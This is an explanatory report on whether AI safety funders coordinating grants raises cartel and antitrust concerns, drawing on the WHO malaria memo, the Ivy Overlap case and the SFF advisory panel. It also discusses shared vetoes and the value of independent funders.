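Arata Kochi, who headed the World Health Organization's malaria programme, made a similar charge against the Gates Foundation in an internal memo that *The New York Times* reported on in February 2008. The foundation had become the dominant funder of malaria research. Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists were now locked into a "cartel", because each one's funding was linked to that of others in the group. He argued that they had an interest in protecting each other's work, which made it increasingly hard to find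 independent reviewers. He also complained that the foundation made its decisions in private and answered only to itself.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, disagreed. He said that the foundation did not hold captive the scientists it supported and that it encouraged outside review.

Kochi was partly objecting to pressure on the World Health Organization to recommend preventive malaria drugs for infants. He thought the evidence was too weak, but the WHO did recommend the treatment for parts of Africa in 2010. So the scientists he criticized may have been right about the drugs, but he could still have been right that reviewers were not independent.

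The cartel in Kochi's memo consisted of grantees who shared one main funder. Two foundations exchanging grant lists would not have caused the problem he described, and might have eased it if the second foundation had used different reviewers. In AI safety, his complaint applies most directly to grantees who judge each other's proposals.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It protects sellers from buyers as well as buyers from sellers. In 1948 the Supreme Court held that sugar refiners in California could violate the act by agreeing on what to pay farmers for sugar beets.

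Courts condemn some agreements, such as ordinary price-fixing between competitors, without examining their effects. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, under which the plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it has benefits, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved them.

Nonprofits have no general exemption from antitrust law. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against limits that American universities had agreed to place on education-related benefits for student athletes. But the Sherman Act applies only to trade or commerce, and some charitable activity is neither. In 1995 a federal appeals court decided that asking for donations was not trade or commerce, and so rejected an animal charity's antitrust claim against the Humane Society of the United States.

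### *United States v. Brown University*

The closest case to coordinated grantmaking concerns student aid. In 1958 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League universities formed the Ivy Overlap Group. According to the Third Circuit's decision in *U.S. v. Brown University in Providence in State of R.I* (1993), they agreed to give aid only to students who needed it, so none of them could attract a brilliant student with a merit scholarship. They also agreed to use the same formula to calculate how much each family could pay. If their figures still differed for a student whom several of them had admitted, they would meet in April to agree on one.

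University officials usually agreed on a compromise when their figures for what a family should pay were more than $500 apart, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Breaking the Trust* (1992). They wanted to avoid bidding wars and to have students choose a university for reasons other than money. Suppose one university expected a family to pay $8,000 and another expected $10,000. If both settled on $9,000, a student who would have accepted the cheaper offer would have to pay $1,000 more and could no longer use one university's offer to bargain with the other.

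The Justice Department sued in May 1991. The Ivy League universities settled, while MIT went to trial and lost. MIT argued on appeal that its aid was charity and that the agreement helped more poor students attend. The appeals court accepted part of this:

- **Aid counts as commerce.** Students buy an education, and aid lowers what they pay for it.
- **The agreement was not automatically illegal.** The universities were nonprofits with an educational purpose, so the court wanted a closer look at what the agreement did.
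- **The trial judge had not looked closely enough.** He had to give proper consideration to the benefits MIT claimed, including benefits to society.

MIT and the government settled before a second trial, so no court issued a final ruling on whether the benefits outweighed the harm. At least one grantmaker, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, had filed a brief on MIT's side.

Judge Weis, dissenting in *United States v. Brown University*, would have gone further. He argued that the Sherman Act's drafters would have been astounded to see it applied to student aid. He quoted Senator Sherman, who saw no need for a clause exempting temperance societies because he did not think the law reached moral or educational associations.

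### The lawsuit over the exemption

In 1994, Congress passed a temporary exemption from antitrust law. It let universities discuss financial aid formulas with each other if they ignored applicants' ability to pay when deciding whom to admit, according to Inside Higher Ed. In January 2022, current and former students sued a group of universities that had relied on the exemption. They claimed that the universities had favored wealthy applicants and so had never qualified for it. The exemption has since expired (The Cornell Daily Sun, *Amid a Flurry of Settlements, Cornell Remains a Defendant*, 2024).

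Ten of the 17 universities settled for a total of $284 million, according to WHYY's *Judge approves $284M settlement with plaintiffs for 10 of 17 universities*. Brown, one of the ten, denied the allegations and said that its participation, which it ended in 2012, had been lawful (Brown University, 2024).

In January 2026 Judge Matthew Kennelly refused to dismiss the claims against the five universities that were still fighting the case. Legal Newsline's *Elite private colleges can’t cap off price-fixing collusion class action* reports that he did not require the students to prove one overarching conspiracy to raise prices. He wrote that even an understanding to exchange information could break the law if it harmed competition. He agreed with the universities that the court had to examine the agreement's actual effects before condemning it.

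A jury was due to hear the case in November 2026. Wood (2026), in *Ill. Aid-Fixing Trial Delayed As 7th Circ. Review Proceeds*, reports that the judge postponed the trial while an appeals court reviews whether the students can sue as a class.

### What carries over to grantmaking

These cases show that good intentions and nonprofit status do not exempt funders from antitrust law, and that sharing information may be enough to get them into legal trouble, even if they never agree on a grant.

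Grants work differently, however. A student can enroll at only one university, so universities' offers compete and an agreement between them removes the competition, whereas a research group can accept money from two funders. If each funder would have given the group $200,000 without knowing about the other, and they agree to give $100,000 each, the group loses $200,000, but another project can gain the same amount if the funders spend what they saved. In the Overlap Group, the common formula was less generous than the federal one wherever the two differed, and the students who lost aid got nothing in return.

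Most grants also differ from student aid in that the funder isn't selling the recipient anything. A court might well decide that a gift to support a charity's general work isn't commerce. It would probably find that harder to conclude about an investment or a contract for a particular piece of research. Lightcone Commons coordinates both gifts and investments in companies, so the law could treat two deals in the same round differently.

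Funders would most resemble the Overlap Group if they agreed on the highest salary any of them would pay a researcher. The cartel in the monopsony example keeps pay at $150,000 this way. Agreeing not to support a particular group would also be risky, because it resembles a boycott. Agreeing to split a cost that each is willing to pay is much easier to defend, because the project gets the money and each funder remains free to give more.

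Under guidance that American antitrust agencies wrote for health care, competitors could usually share data on prices or pay if a third party collected it, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five organizations contributed. No contributor could account for more than a quarter of any statistic, and readers had to be unable to identify any contributor's figures. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023 and their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

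A shared grant round would not have met those conditions anyway. Participants need to see current plans with names attached, because an average of last spring's grants wouldn't show whether a lab still needs $80,000. They would have to argue that their exchange doesn't harm competition, or that its benefits outweigh the harm.

Law360's *Mass. Judge Lets Early-Decision Antitrust Suit Proceed* reports on another university case, in which a judge allowed a lawsuit against 32 universities over early-decision admissions to proceed but dismissed the claims against a consortium and two application services that had allegedly helped them. The dismissal offers little protection to people who run shared grant platforms, because it is one early ruling about college admissions. It offers even less to those who also help choose the grants.

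### SFF's advisory panel

SFF's Advisory Organizations Panel came closer to a shared veto than any other arrangement AI safety funders have tried. The panel consisted of nine outside organizations that advised on disputed grants in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) chose them from organizations it had worked with or recommended for funding. The four that agreed to be named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

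SFC first told the people choosing grants that the panel could approve or veto proposals by vote. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that the panel has no decision-making power and attributes the earlier description to confusion inside SFC. SFC used the members' opinions to decide which grants it would refuse to handle.

The change matters a great deal because nine organizations with the power to block a grant would be deciding together whether another group gets money, whereas one organization deciding what it will handle is exercising its own judgment. Even so, SFC's refusal can keep an applicant from receiving money that SFF's evaluators have recommended.

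Conflicts of interest remain a problem. SFC says it particularly values advice from organizations active in the same area as the proposed grant. They know the subject best, but they may compete with the applicant for staff, attention and money. FAR.AI was on the panel in the year SFF recommended $875,000 for it. This does not show that FAR.AI judged anyone unfairly, and it may not have reviewed any direct competitors. But an applicant can't check, because five members are anonymous and SFC shows individual opinions only to its own staff and the funders. Evaluators typically see just the number of positive and negative opinions.

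SFC keeps individual opinions private so that members can speak freely. It could maintain that privacy and still reassure applicants by publishing a rule that members do not review proposals from their close competitors.

Lightcone Commons, by contrast, ruled out vetoes. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to criticize each other's plans and still split the cost of projects they both like. This makes a boycott difficult, since one willing funder is enough to support a project. It also means that the funders in a round can't stop a grant, even if nearly all of them consider it dangerous.

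### The case for a shared veto

A funder's freedom to support a project is less appealing if the project can harm people who had no say in funding it. For example, publishing a method for removing the safeguards from AI models could help criminals. A shared veto would protect against the unilateralist's curse by keeping one optimistic funder from going ahead alone.

The harm a veto does depends on how many objections are needed to block a grant. Suppose nine reviewers judge each project independently. Each has a 50 percent chance of objecting to a harmful project, a 5 percent chance of objecting to an ordinary good one, and a 30 percent chance of objecting to a good but controversial one.

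| Objections needed to block | Harmful project blocked | Ordinary good project blocked | Controversial good project blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 37% | 96% |
| 3 | 91% | 1% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | almost 0% | 10% |

Giving every reviewer a veto would block far too many good projects. Requiring three objections to reject a project works well for ordinary projects but still blocks more than half of the controversial ones, which critics of coordination want to protect. The results would be worse if reviewers competed with the applicant or took their opinions from each other.

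A veto therefore makes most sense for the few projects whose possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, such as work that reveals how to make a biological weapon. A funder could ask specialists to review that danger alone, then give the applicant the specialists' reasons and a chance to fix the problem. A veto makes little sense for a project that might only embarrass the field or annoy a government, because people with different politics will disagree about whether that is harmful.

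A binding veto would be harder to defend legally than an exchange of warnings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, because the Court would not accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. The *Brown* decision left more room for claims of social benefit, but funders would be unwise to depend on that. They can get much of a veto's protection by warning each other of dangers and then deciding separately.

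### What independent funders add

Suppose 200 good projects apply to a funder that recognizes 70 percent of them. It supports 140 and misses 60. A second funder with equally good but independent judgment would support 42 of those 60. If the second funder copied the first's decisions on half of the projects, it would support only 21 of them. A new funder can therefore add much less to a field than its budget suggests.

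Coefficient Giving accepts that other funders can correct its blind spots and has sometimes wished they had made different bets. It also thinks independence matters more in policy work than in most charity, because people judge a policy group by who pays for it. A conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy from European ones. So Coefficient usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money. This gives a group more varied donors, but if they all follow Coefficient's advice, they will also miss the projects Coefficient misses.

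A grantmaker at EA Funds argued in an online discussion that three to five large donors might be ideal for the effective altruism movement. With fewer, too much depended on one or two funders. But the grantmaker didn't think more was always better, because coordination helped funders start new organizations and keep money away from harmful projects. Coordination also saved work. The grantmaker said that in late 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF had approved the same three grants, which created a lot of unnecessary administration. Another participant pointed out that five donors would add little if they all unknowingly relied on the same expert.

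Astralis protects a different kind of independence by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. According to Manifund, it also takes none from governments or from political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its budget. Its grantees can criticize AI companies without anyone suspecting that a company's money influenced what they say. Astralis will turn down more money under this policy if employees of those companies give as much as other funders expect.

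By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the fund's supporters, alongside philanthropic donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Companies can offer researchers expertise and access that a foundation can't, so a field probably benefits from having both kinds of funder, but a group that wants to investigate the companies has more use for a funder like Astralis.

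A funder that refuses corporate donations can still have ties to the industry. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic as other investors. Some of them may have sold or given away their shares since then. But several of the largest AI safety funders got their money from people or organizations that had invested in Anthropic, and an applicant who wanted to campaign against the company might reasonably ask about this.

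Coefficient has tried to deal with this problem for its new investments. Manifund reports that when Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. This lets Coefficient fund AI policy work without standing to profit from its effect on those companies. The conflict of interest would otherwise be large, because Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.
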